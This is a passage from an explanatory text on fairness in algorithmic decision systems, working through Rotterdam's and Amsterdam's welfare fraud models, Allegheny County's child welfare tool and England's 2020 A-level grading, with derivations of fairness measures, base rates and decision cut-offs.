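An organisation can collect such data for testing and still keep them out of the model, such as by storing them in a separate file that only evaluators may open. The definitions also need care. The auditors counted a household as Black if anyone named in the report was Black, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues required at least one Black child. People who distrust an agency have some reason to withhold their ethnicity, because its promises about how it will use the data may not last.

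### Changing one input in Rotterdam

Rotterdam's welfare fraud model shows how other variables can stand in for ethnicity when a model leaves it out. From 2017 to 2021 the city used the model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients and investigated roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores each year. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, and *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras et al., Lighthouse Reports, 2023) reports that it used 315 variables, including age, gender, neighbourhood, the length of past relationships and dozens of details about appointments. About 20 concerned language, and others came from caseworkers' opinions. According to a WIRED story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, one caseworker had written that a woman's "clothing, makeup, and/or hairstyle" did not suit a job application. The story adds that race, ethnicity and place of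 birth were not among the variables.

To isolate the effect of a variable, the journalists made two copies of the training data, set the variable to one value for everyone in the first copy and another for everyone in the second, and compared the scores. When they changed only gender, women were about 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the top 10% of scores. People who had not passed the city's Dutch requirement were more than 1.5 times as likely to be in that group as people who had passed it 720 days earlier. When the journalists changed all the variables for Dutch proficiency together, people who spoke Dutch poorly were about 2.2 times as likely to be in the top group as people who spoke it well.

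Women's average score in the real data was only 0.01 higher than men's, but the difference grew to almost 0.02 when only gender changed. Other characteristics more common among women lowered their scores, so an ordinary comparison of groups would have missed part of gender's effect.

Braun and colleagues set out the limits of the method. It creates some people who are unlikely to exist, such as a recipient over 60 with a small child. The city also withheld the outcomes of past investigations, so the journalists could not tell whether the groups with higher scores had broken the rules more often. Changing an input also does not show what would happen if the city deleted the variable and retrained the model, because the new model could put more weight on related variables.

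Some problems came from the available data. Age was by far the most important variable, but the training data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have had about 880. Many recipients had the language code 0, which the city could not explain, and they were over-represented in the top group. People with weak Dutch were less likely to have caseworker comments in fields such as "attitude", and for one profile the journalists tested, the missing comments raised the score slightly.

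Rotterdam changed its selection of variables four times before it suspended the model in 2021, and it later acknowledged that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that scrutiny of the model's categories could have revealed its biases before the city used it. That seems right about language, since 20 language variables should have prompted questions. It seems less plausible for the bias involving missing comments, which probably only a test of the trained model would have revealed.

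### Training again without the contested variables

The auditors in Allegheny could go further than the journalists in Rotterdam, because the county gave them training data with outcomes, about 800 variables for each family, and the model's weights. They concentrated on records of juvenile probation, on behavioural health, and on variables that state whether a person has "ever" been in some system. A family can do nothing about the last kind. A parent who spent one night in the county jail at 19 still counts as having been there at 40, whatever the charge and whether or not a conviction followed. These variables mark Black households more often than others:

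| At least one person in the household has ever been | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| On juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| In the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Eligible for certain public benefits | 97% | 80% |

The benefits row matters less for the version that the auditors retrained, because its developers had left out at least some of those variables.

That version of the model gave weight to three behavioural health variables. Two recorded whether the child or the alleged perpetrator had any history with the county's behavioural health services, and the third counted the days since a parent last used them. The auditors compared people who matched on every variable except the one about the perpetrator, and found that scores were 0 to 3 points higher when the perpetrator had a record. Three points can raise a child's score from 15 to 18, where the county investigates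 by default.

When the auditors retrained the model without juvenile probation data, its AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737. This means the model correctly ranked two fewer of every 1,000 pairs of a child who was removed and one who was not. Dropping the "ever in" variables had the same effect, and dropping all the contested variables together lowered the AUC by less than 0.01.

This is a case of model multiplicity, the existence of several models that are about equally accurate but treat individuals or groups differently. The tool's developers had met it themselves. While building version 2 they compared LASSO with random forest and XGBoost, two methods that combine hundreds of decision trees:

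| | LASSO | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.760 | 0.763 | 0.758 |
| Reports flagged as high risk | 23.8% | 25.1% | 26.2% |
| Share of reports leading to a removal that the flag caught | 53.7% | 56.6% | 57.4% |
| Reports flagged as low risk | 4.1% | 2.8% | 2.9% |

The three AUCs are within each other's margins of error, but Vaithianathan and colleagues point out that the models flag different families. The developers chose LASSO partly because a plain set of weights is easier to check and repair.

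Multiplicity allows a test that any developer can run on a contested variable:

1. Fix the target, the data, the selection rule and the measures of accuracy in advance.
2. Train the model with all the candidate variables.
3. Remove the contested ones and repeat the whole procedure, selection included. Setting their weights to zero in the old model is not enough, because a new model may rely on substitutes.
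4. Compare accuracy overall, at the cut-off and for each group.
5. Compare who is flagged, person by person.

The last step matters because similar totals can hide differences in who is flagged. Suppose the benefits agency trains one model with applicants' addresses and one without. Each flags 150 applications and finds 60 errors, but only 110 applications appear on both lists. The choice of model then determines which of two groups of 40 people is investigated, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer either model.

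In Allegheny, the retrained models only modestly changed which households were flagged. Without probation data, the share of households with a probation record that the tool labelled high risk fell by over 10%. Among reports that named five or more people, the tool recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others. Removing the "ever in" variables narrowed this gap only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points, presumably because other variables carried similar information. The audit therefore gives stronger evidence that the county could do without these variables than that dropping them would greatly reduce inequality. The argument that a family's past should not count against it forever does not depend on the size of the gap.

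AUC, the auditors' measure of accuracy, is also an incomplete test because it averages over every possible pair of cases, while the county acts mainly on the highest scores. In the developers' comparison of three models, XGBoost had the lowest AUC but caught the largest share of removals, because it flagged more families. A loss of 0.002 in AUC could therefore mean a larger loss of accuracy for the most endangered children, or no loss for them at all. A better test would compare the share of removals caught at the county's cut-off with and without the contested variables.

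### The case for using all the data

Before the launch, the county asked two ethicists, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, to review the tool. Their review appears in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). They reason that screeners make these decisions anyway, so the tool should be compared with what screeners do without it. A more accurate instrument subjects fewer families to needless suspicion and overlooks fewer children in danger. Dare and Gambrill could hardly imagine an ethical objection to using "the most accurate predictive instrument".

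They also noted that the tool draws on a family's records only after somebody has reported a concern, which gives at least some reason to look at them. Scoring every child at birth would lack that reason. They recommended rules for using information about people who are not the main subject of the call. They accepted that racial disparities in the records might lead the tool to overstate a family's risk, but distinguished it from predictive policing, where biased records lead to more stops and arrests. In their view, a high score here leads to help and to a closer look, which can correct the mistake.

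The Allegheny County Department of Human Services agreed in its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017) and went further. It considered consent and privacy irrelevant because it already held the data and screeners could already see them. The county gave a similar answer about disability when it told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) that it had used data linked to disabilities because they can help to predict removal.

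The comparison with unaided screeners is the strongest part of this case. Vaithianathan and colleagues applied their model to past reports and found that screeners had dismissed 25% of those in its highest-scoring group and investigated 24% of those in its lowest. The model's own target defines these groups, so the figures cannot prove that the screeners were wrong, but such inconsistent decisions are hard to defend.

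The accuracy argument supports having a tool much better than it supports any particular variable. If two versions differ by 0.002 in AUC, accuracy is barely a reason to choose one over the other, and a small objection to a variable may be enough to decide between them. A closer look is also probably not harmless. The developers wrote that an investigation can damage a family and that society should want fewer of them, other things being equal. As for access, a screener who reads about a night in jail twenty years ago can decide that it has no bearing on the call, while a weight in a model applies to every family with that record. The county could reply that this freedom is what made screeners inconsistent. Both points are true, and how much consistency is worth here should depend on the size of the accuracy loss.

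### Trying every combination

Retraining a model without one set of variables tests only that choice, but choices interact. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) adapts multiverse analysis, a method from psychology. The analyst lists the options for every decision, runs every combination and records the accuracy and fairness of each result.

The benefits agency might list these:

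- address in or out (2 options)
- past claims in or out (2)
- a weak, medium or strong LASSO penalty (3)
- applications with missing payslips dropped or kept (2)
- the test on all past cases, or only on those that the agency checked at random (2)

This gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 results from 24 models, because the last choice affects only the evaluation. Suppose the gap in wrong flags between two groups ranges from 1 to 9 percentage points, and nearly all the low values come from models without the address. Managers then know that they should discuss the address carefully and needn't do the same for the penalty.

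Simson and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts who has public health insurance and found that evaluation choices could produce very different fairness figures for the same model. A developer could therefore make a discriminatory model look fair just by choosing a favorable evaluation. Publishing the whole grid makes this harder.

The grid contains only the options that somebody thought to list, and it grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no choices give 1,024 combinations. The choice of target is the least likely to be included. CarCorp's analysts, for example, lacked the data to test the alternative target they abandoned.

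The law could require developers to look for equally accurate models that treat groups more evenly. American employment law contains part of this idea. A hiring practice that disadvantages one group can be unlawful even if the employer meant no harm. The employer can show that the practice is necessary for the job, but it still loses if the challenger identifies an alternative that would meet the employer's needs with less disparity and the employer refuses to adopt it. Rejected applicants can rarely identify such an alternative because they have neither the data nor the model. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that multiplicity, the existence of many equally accurate models for the same task, makes such alternatives common. They conclude that companies should have a duty to make a reasonable search for them before using a model for jobs, housing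 or credit.

It is hard to decide how far a developer should search for a less discriminatory model. With 200 people from each group in the test data and 15% of them flagged, the measured gap between the groups has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. A developer who tries 50 models will probably find one whose gap looks small by luck, so the chosen model needs a second test on fresh data. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) conclude for related reasons that no purely numerical definition will work and that the legal standard has to depend on what search was reasonable. Enforcement has also weakened. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give lower priority to cases that rest on unequal effects alone, although the order did not change the employment statute.

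A search also needs a measure of discrimination before it can start. A model that flags an equal share of each group may still have unequal error rates, and reducing one gap may widen the other.

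## Choosing the ethical principle the system must satisfy

An agency can measure all of these gaps, but the measurements do not settle which one it ought to close. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, suggest starting from what people value and deriving the measure from that. They put six questions to the deployer and to the people it decides about:

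1. What does the deployer gain or lose from each possible decision?
2. What does the affected person gain or lose?
3. Which groups should the deployer compare?
4. What gives people an equal claim to the benefit?
5. Which pattern of justice should the benefits follow: equality, priority for the worst off, or enough for everyone?
6. How much of its own gain should the deployer give up to get there?

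### How a bank might answer

Hertweck and colleagues use the example of a simplified bank that earns 10% interest on a loan if the customer repays it and loses the whole sum otherwise. On average, the bank gains only if the chance of repayment is above about 91%. For the applicant, the researchers assign 10 points to a loan that is repaid, −5 to one that ends in default, −1 to a refusal if the person would have repaid, and 0 to a refusal if not. On these points, a loan is better than a refusal for anyone with more than about a 31% chance of repaying. Between 31% and 91%, the applicant would benefit from a loan that the bank would rather not make, and a more accurate prediction does not remove that conflict.

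The researchers compare only the women and men who would repay, because in their example nobody has a claim to a loan they would default on. They also want deployers to compare groups only if membership plausibly causes some of the inequality. Otherwise a bank could choose to compare groups whose results happen to be equal.

People who agree on all of this may still disagree about the fifth question. Suppose the bank has equal numbers of male and female customers and can choose between four rules. The table gives each group's average benefit under each rule, in points.

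| Rule | Men | Women | Who would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | Someone who asks only that each group gets at least 3, if A is the most profitable |
| B | 4 | 4 | Someone who wants the smallest possible gap |
| C | 6 | 5 | Someone who wants the worse-off group to have as much as possible |
| D | 9 | 4 | Someone who adds up the benefits but counts the worse-off group's twice |

Women get no more from rule B than from rule D, while men get five points less. Strict equality here makes one group worse off without benefiting anyone, which philosophers call levelling down. Most common fairness measures require equality, so they carry the same risk. For example, a welfare agency could close a gap in wrong flags by investigating more innocent people in the group that had fewer wrong flags.

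For the sixth question, Hertweck and colleagues tried about 40,000 combinations of cut-offs for women and men on a German credit dataset. The most profitable combination gave women who would repay a lower average benefit than men who would repay. The researchers then kept only the combinations in which the bank could not earn more without reducing the worse-off group's average benefit. Most of these would have lost the bank money. Among the profitable ones, beyond a certain point, a small increase in profit greatly reduced the worse-off group's benefit. A bank and its customers' representatives would want to know where that point is before they negotiate, but the researchers offer no theory for deciding where to settle.

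Even the best available trade-off between fairness and performance can be hard to defend. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove that when a deployer is allowed to treat groups separately, the best trade-offs always use a separate cut-off for each group, which the law may forbid. For some fairness measures, the best rule even selects people below a cut-off instead of above it. For example, if an employer must ensure that its hires from each group are equally likely to succeed, it could comply by passing over the strongest candidates in the stronger group.

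The usual measures follow from particular answers to the second and fourth questions. A welfare agency that wants equality could choose among these:

| Whom the agency compares | What it counts as harm | What it should equalise |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | Any investigation | Share flagged |
| All applicants | An unnecessary investigation | False positive share |
| Applicants who need no investigation | Any investigation | False positive rate |
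| Applicants whom the system flags | An unnecessary investigation | False discovery rate |

### What Amsterdam chose

Amsterdam made this choice openly and then tested the result. Its welfare department began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019, the year a national scandal broke over an algorithm for childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Smart Check was meant to replace a caseworker's first review of each welfare application and select which ones to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

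Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people and reject a larger share of those it investigated, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to do better than its caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that one city document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 people kept out of debt collection.

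The model used 15 variables, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that lets staff see how each variable affects a score, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The city sent applications that scored above 0.56 to investigators. Setting the cut-off there implies a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is.

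The target variable was whether an application was "investigation worthy". The city admitted that staff could interpret this label subjectively. More than half of the training cases had the label, although caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the city's welfare population.

The city decided to equalise the false positive share because needless investigations harm people, and it wanted any such harm to fall evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on how efficient the predictions were.

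This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because the false positive share does not account for a harm that the city itself had named. One purpose of Smart Check was to catch mistakes before they turned into debts. An applicant whose mistake goes unnoticed may have to repay the money later, so a missed case can hurt the applicant as well as the city.

### One model, four verdicts

The city gave Lighthouse Reports results for its first model, broken down by group:

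| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Who does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

An official defending the model could truthfully have said that a flag was more likely to be wrong for a Dutch applicant than for a non-Dutch one. A critic could have replied, also truthfully, that among applicants who needed no investigation, those who were not Dutch were 1.7 times as likely to get one. Both claims describe the same model, with the same cut-off, applied to the same people.

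They can both be right because the two groups have different base rates. These rates are not published, but they follow from the published figures. Wrong flags hit 13.70% of all Dutch applicants and 25.86% of the Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, so 13.70 / 25.86 = 53% of Dutch applicants needed no investigation. The Dutch base rate, the share who did need one, is therefore about 47%. The same calculation for non-Dutch applicants gives 17.68 / 43.88 = 40%, and a base rate of about 60%.

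Correct flags make up 34.58 − 13.70 = 20.88% of Dutch applicants, so the system catches 20.88 / 47, or about 44%, of true cases in that group. Among non-Dutch applicants, it catches 35.36 / 60, or about 59%.

A formula connects these quantities, and it takes four steps to derive:

1. Among flagged people, the ratio of wrong flags to right flags is false discovery rate / (1 − false discovery rate).
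2. As a share of the whole group, right flags equal the base rate times the share of true cases caught.
3. Multiplying the two gives wrong flags as a share of the whole group.
4. Dividing by (1 − base rate), the share of the group that nobody should flag, gives the false positive rate.

**false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [false discovery rate / (1 − false discovery rate)] × share of true cases caught**

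For Dutch applicants this is 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44, or about 26%. For non-Dutch applicants it is 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59, or about 44%. Both match the table.

If the base rates of two groups differ, the first bracket differs, so the other three quantities cannot all be equal across the groups unless the system never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone correctly. Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017 in a study of tools that predict reoffending. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had reached a related result in 2016.

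The theorem rules out equality on every measure at once, but a model can still improve on every measure at once. Lighthouse Reports draws a stronger conclusion than the theorem supports when it says that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. Suppose better data allowed the city to build a more accurate model. Out of 100 Dutch applicants, it flags 38 of the 47 who need investigation and 5 of the other 53. Out of 100 non-Dutch applicants, it flags 48 of the 60 who need investigation and 5 of the other 40.

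| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | First model | Invented better model |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 10.0 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 3.1 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 2.2 |

All four gaps are smaller, but three remain. Whack-a-mole does describe what happens if the city keeps the first model and only raises the cut-off for non-Dutch applicants. The model then wrongly flags fewer of them, but its remaining flags against them are usually more reliable, so their false discovery rate falls even further below the rate for Dutch applicants. An agency told that a trade-off is inevitable should therefore ask whether anyone has tried to improve the model.

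The city's chosen measure can be equal across groups even when non-Dutch applicants who need no investigation are more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones. Suppose the city had achieved perfect equality, with a false positive share of 13.7% in both groups. Only about 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants, so the same share of wrong flags would have fallen on a smaller part of the non-Dutch group. The false positive rate would have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants.

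All these figures except the share flagged also depend on the subjective label. Suppose that out of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, staff had wrongly judged four of the flagged ones to be worth investigating. Correcting those four labels would raise the non-Dutch false discovery rate from 33.3% to 40.9%, above the Dutch rate. Non-Dutch applicants would then do worse on the one measure that had been worse for Dutch applicants.

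### Correcting the model, and the pilot

The first tests used applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts checked the applications that the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other people.

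The team then reweighted the training data, which means that some past cases counted for more than others when the model learned. A standard version of the method works like this. Suppose that the data contain 600 Western applicants, 45% of them labelled investigation worthy, and 400 non-Western applicants, 60% of them with that label. The overall share is 51%. The analysts choose weights that make both groups look as if their share were 51%:

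| | Weight if labelled worthy | Weight if not |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 1.13 | 0.89 |
| Non-Western | 0.85 | 1.23 |

In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label, so the model is less likely to rely on proxies for nationality. Weighting corrects the data if the original difference came from prejudiced caseworkers, but distorts them, perhaps for a good reason, if the difference was real. The records cannot show which is true because they cover only people whom caseworkers had already chosen to investigate.

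The correction worked by the city's measure, because Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. The model also performed better than the caseworkers in internal tests. But the team had corrected only for nationality. The bias against men remained, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false positive rate between full-time parents and other applicants had grown. The city later said it had not looked at whether applicants had children. The gap in false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew substantially.

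In 2023 the city tested the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in a pilot that lasted about three months. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while *Researchworthiness*, the city's Algorithm Register entry for the model, dates it from April to July. The bias had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

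The extra investigations are easier to explain than the reversed bias. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cut-off was too low for real applications, since a far smaller share of them needed investigation than in the training data. If the first model's false positive rates and shares caught had stayed the same while the base rate fell to 7% in both groups, about nine in ten of its flags would have been wrong.

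Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Chance may have contributed, but it is probably not the whole explanation. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 22% of the women and 18% of the men, which would match the reported ratio. The gap of 4 percentage points would have a standard error of about 2, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about one time in twenty. The applicants may also have differed from the earlier ones. Either way, the city was too confident about new cases because the model had passed a bias test on old ones.

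Smaller groups make the problem worse. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned before the pilot that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Five yes-or-no characteristics divide 1,600 applicants into 32 groups averaging 50 people each, too few to detect anything but a very large gap.

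In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. Some of the team had wanted another 12 months. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping was also a choice, because it returned applicants to caseworkers whose decisions the city had found to be biased too.

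In a 2024 letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink announced a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. This would give an estimate of each group's base rate that does not depend on whom staff already distrust. Smart Check would have been easier to judge if the city had started with random checks.

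### Keeping the spread of grades steady

All the measures above compare a decision with a true answer about each person. In summer 2020 England had no such answer for its A-level pupils, because the government had cancelled their exams during the pandemic. These exams decide most university places. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked schools to propose a grade for each pupil and to rank the pupils in each subject. The proposed grades were much higher than the results of earlier years.

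The government had told Ofqual to keep the national spread of grades similar to previous years. For most classes, Ofqual therefore started from the school's recent results in the subject, adjusted them for how well that year's pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades in the order teachers had ranked the pupils. If the method allowed a class of 20 one A*, three As, eight Bs, six Cs and two Ds, the pupil ranked fifth got a B, even if the teachers had proposed an A or the pupil would have earned one in the exam.

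A reasonable argument for this principle is that universities and employers seldom adjust a grade for the year it was earned, so a sudden rise in grades is unfair to people who took the exams a year earlier. In terms of the six questions, the government compared whole year groups and wanted them treated equally. This put strong pupils at schools with weak past results at a disadvantage, which could not have been measured by counting wrong flags because nobody knew what those pupils would have scored.

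Nearly 40% of grades came out lower than teachers had proposed. Very small classes mostly kept their teachers' grades because they had too few past results for the method to work, and such classes were more common in private schools. After several days of protest, the government gave way and let pupils keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. The share of A and A* grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third. The decision protected individual pupils but made grades less comparable between years.

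The government had announced its commitment to stable standards months before the results. The principle sounded harmless in the abstract, and few people objected until they could see how it affected particular pupils. Showing what the same method would have done to the previous year's pupils might have prompted those objections before the results came out.

### Who should choose

City officials chose Smart Check's principle. They consulted Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission, and all three approved of the project. They also consulted the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. After the council commented, the city used fewer variables and dropped age. But the council mainly wanted the city to stop. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, and that checking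 everybody was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city went ahead with Smart Check. Open Research Amsterdam, a website for research about the city, lists Smart Check as an example of citizen participation and calls the council's input valuable. The elected city council heard of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had set for the pilot to start. Open Research Amsterdam's *Citizen participation in the use of algorithms by the municipality of Amsterdam* describes a survey in May that asked residents whether and how they wanted to take part in decisions about the city's algorithms. The city had made the main choices about Smart Check long before that survey.

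If an organisation does ask early, it may get answers that do not fit the standard measures. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked 18 people without AI training to write their own tests of fairness for a credit-rating model. With help from the researchers and some software, they produced 47:

| Kind of test | Number |
|---|---|
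| Rules about which variables the model may use, or how much weight they may have | 18 |
| One of the eight existing measures that the researchers had explained | 15 |
| A combination of existing measures | 8 |
| A new measure of outcomes | 6 |

The largest category concerns how the model reaches its result, which none of Amsterdam's four measures covers. Participants also chose unusual groups to compare. Of the 15 tests that used an existing measure, only two concerned the legally protected characteristics of age and gender. One of the others checked whether unskilled workers with good credit were as likely as others with good credit to get a good rating.

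These were 18 people recruited through a university, with an average age of 31, so their answers are weak evidence of what the public thinks. Some of their rules would also fail to achieve what they wanted. Ten of the tests required the developer to exclude certain variables, but race still affected the Allegheny model's results after its developers left it out. Someone who wants a model to ignore gender may really want women and men to get equal results, which only a test of outcomes can check.

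A larger survey seems to have produced a different result. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 people in the United States to choose between a more accurate system and a less biased one. Most chose the more accurate system: 80% for prison sentences, 78% for health insurance, 75% for mortgages and 68% for hiring.

The survey does not show that the public accepts bias. It described bias as favouring brunettes, which has no history of exclusion, and the researchers deliberately chose mild wording. The option without any bias was also extreme, because its results were "highly incorrect". Real trade-offs can be much smaller. In Allegheny, dropping the juvenile probation data lowered the AUC by only 0.002.

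The survey shows more clearly how much the setting matters. Asked to choose between less bias and better protection against an employee learning whose data had trained the system, 76% of participants prioritized less bias in hiring, but 60% prioritized privacy for mortgages. Participants rated human decisions as more acceptable than automated ones in every setting except insurance, where they rated the two about equally. A deployer therefore cannot choose its principle based on what people preferred in another field.

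Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that such choices belong to democratic politics, including public debate as well as elections. Developers lack the authority to make them for a public agency, and a clever philosophical defence will not save a principle that the public rejects. He also draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that people cannot rank their values in the abstract, and that they discover their preferences only when they compare specific policies. The A-level protests fit that account well.

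This suggests a division of work. People who have been through an investigation know best how it harms them, so they should have the most influence over the second question, and a good deal over the third and fourth. Analysts can build several versions of the system and show how each would have affected last year's applicants. An elected body should then choose one of the versions or no system at all, and decide in advance what result would make it stop using the system. Private companies, such as banks and employers, have no elected body to ask, so the law has to set the minimum, and a panel of customers or applicants can advise on the rest.

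### Whether fairness measures distract from the policy

Narayanan's larger complaint is that comparing groups has pushed aside the question of whether a policy is just. His main example is COMPAS, software that American courts have used to predict reoffending. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica showed that the software's false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and years of research on that gap followed. Narayanan points out that even without the gap, courts would still be detaining people for crimes they had not committed yet, which some philosophers consider wrong whoever the defendant is.

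Narayanan also uses hiring software as an example. Vendors advertise that their tools have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its tool predicts job performance. One video-interview tool gave the same candidate a much higher score when journalists added a bookshelf to the background. A tool that rejected applicants at random would be useless, but it would have the same rejection rate and false positive rate for every group, so it would pass two of the four tests in the Amsterdam table.

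Smart Check supports part of this complaint. In March 2022, the Participation Council objected that the city should not screen everyone to find a few. Equalising a measure across groups could not have answered that objection, and the city spent another 20 months on the project. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. That question is about the project's goal, and a team busy reweighting its data has little reason to raise it.

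But in Amsterdam, a bad test result stopped the project after objections of principle had failed to. When Groot Wassink explained why he had ended the pilot, he said he would have found it hard to defend an algorithm with so much bias. The Participation Council had long said that the existing process was discriminatory, and the city's tests put figures on the caseworkers' errors, which the city might never have examined without the model. Narayanan himself accepts that unequal error rates are worth measuring. He wants people to treat them as a warning that something may be wrong with the whole system, and never as a target that makes the system acceptable once it is met.

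He also concedes that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay deeper reform. The danger is probably greatest when an organisation starts with the measure and never asks what its decisions do to people. An honest answer to the second of the six questions can lead the organisation to re-examine the policy. Narayanan describes a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing tool can identify defendants who pose such a risk.

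## Turning scores into decisions: cut-offs, labels and defaults

The people in Stevenson and Mayson's study in effect set a cut-off, since their answers implied how much risk would justify jailing someone. Every system that sorts people by score needs a cut-off, and simple algebra relates it to the harms of acting and of not acting.

Let *p* be the probability that a case is a true one, *W* the cost of a wrong flag and *M* the cost of a missed case. If the agency flags the case, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *W*. If it does not, the expected harm is *p* × *M*. Flagging does less harm when (1 − *p*)*W* is smaller than *pM*, which rearranges to:

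**flag if *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)**

If a missed case is three times as bad as a wrong flag, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 3) = 25%. The same rule gives the 91% cut-off for bank loans, because a default costs the bank ten times what it loses by turning away a good customer, and 10 / (10 + 1) is about 91%. If each investigation also costs *K* in staff time, whatever it finds, the cut-off rises to (*W* + *K*) / (*W* + *M*), where *W* is the cost of a wrong flag and *M* is the cost of a missed case.

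The rule applies to each case, and an average over all flagged cases can hide a bad cut-off. The invented benefits agency flagged 150 applications and found 60 of the 100 errors. Suppose that the 100 highest-scoring applications contain 50 of those errors and the next 50 contain only 10. Suppose also that a wrong flag does 1 unit of harm and a missed error does 2, so the cut-off should be 33%. Flagging all 150 does 170 units of harm (90 from wrong flags and 80 from missed errors), compared with 200 for flagging nobody. But flagging only the first 100 does 150 (50 + 100), so the last 50 flags add 20 units of harm.

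### What Amsterdam's 0.56 implies

Amsterdam's cut-off for Smart Check was 0.56. If *W* / (*W* + *M*) is 0.56, then *W* / *M* is 0.56 / 0.44, or about 1.27. The city was therefore acting as if a wrongful investigation were about 1.27 times as bad as missing an application that deserved one, which is consistent with its aim of having fewer investigations.

This holds only if the scores were calibrated, meaning that about 56% of applications scored 0.56 really deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports concluded that they were not well calibrated, because such applications were much more common in the training data than in practice. A rough correction takes three steps:

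1. Turn the score into odds: 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27.
2. Multiply by the odds of a true case in real life. At the 7% that caseworkers flagged, these are 0.07 / 0.93 = 0.075, on the assumption that the odds in the training data were even. This gives 0.096.
3. Turn the result back into a probability: 0.096 / 1.096, or about 9%.

A 9% cut-off makes sense only if a missed case is about ten times as bad as a wrongful investigation, which is a very different judgement from the ratio of 1.27. To act on that ratio, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94. These figures depend on the 7%, which may not be the true base rate, and they assume that deserving applications looked the same in both sets of data. Still, the error is too large to infer the city's values from the 0.56 alone.

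### Cut-offs set by capacity

Many agencies do not choose a probability cut-off. Lighthouse Reports found that Rotterdam, for example, investigated the people at the top of its ranked list. This keeps the workload predictable, and it works with uncalibrated scores as long as they rank people in the right order.

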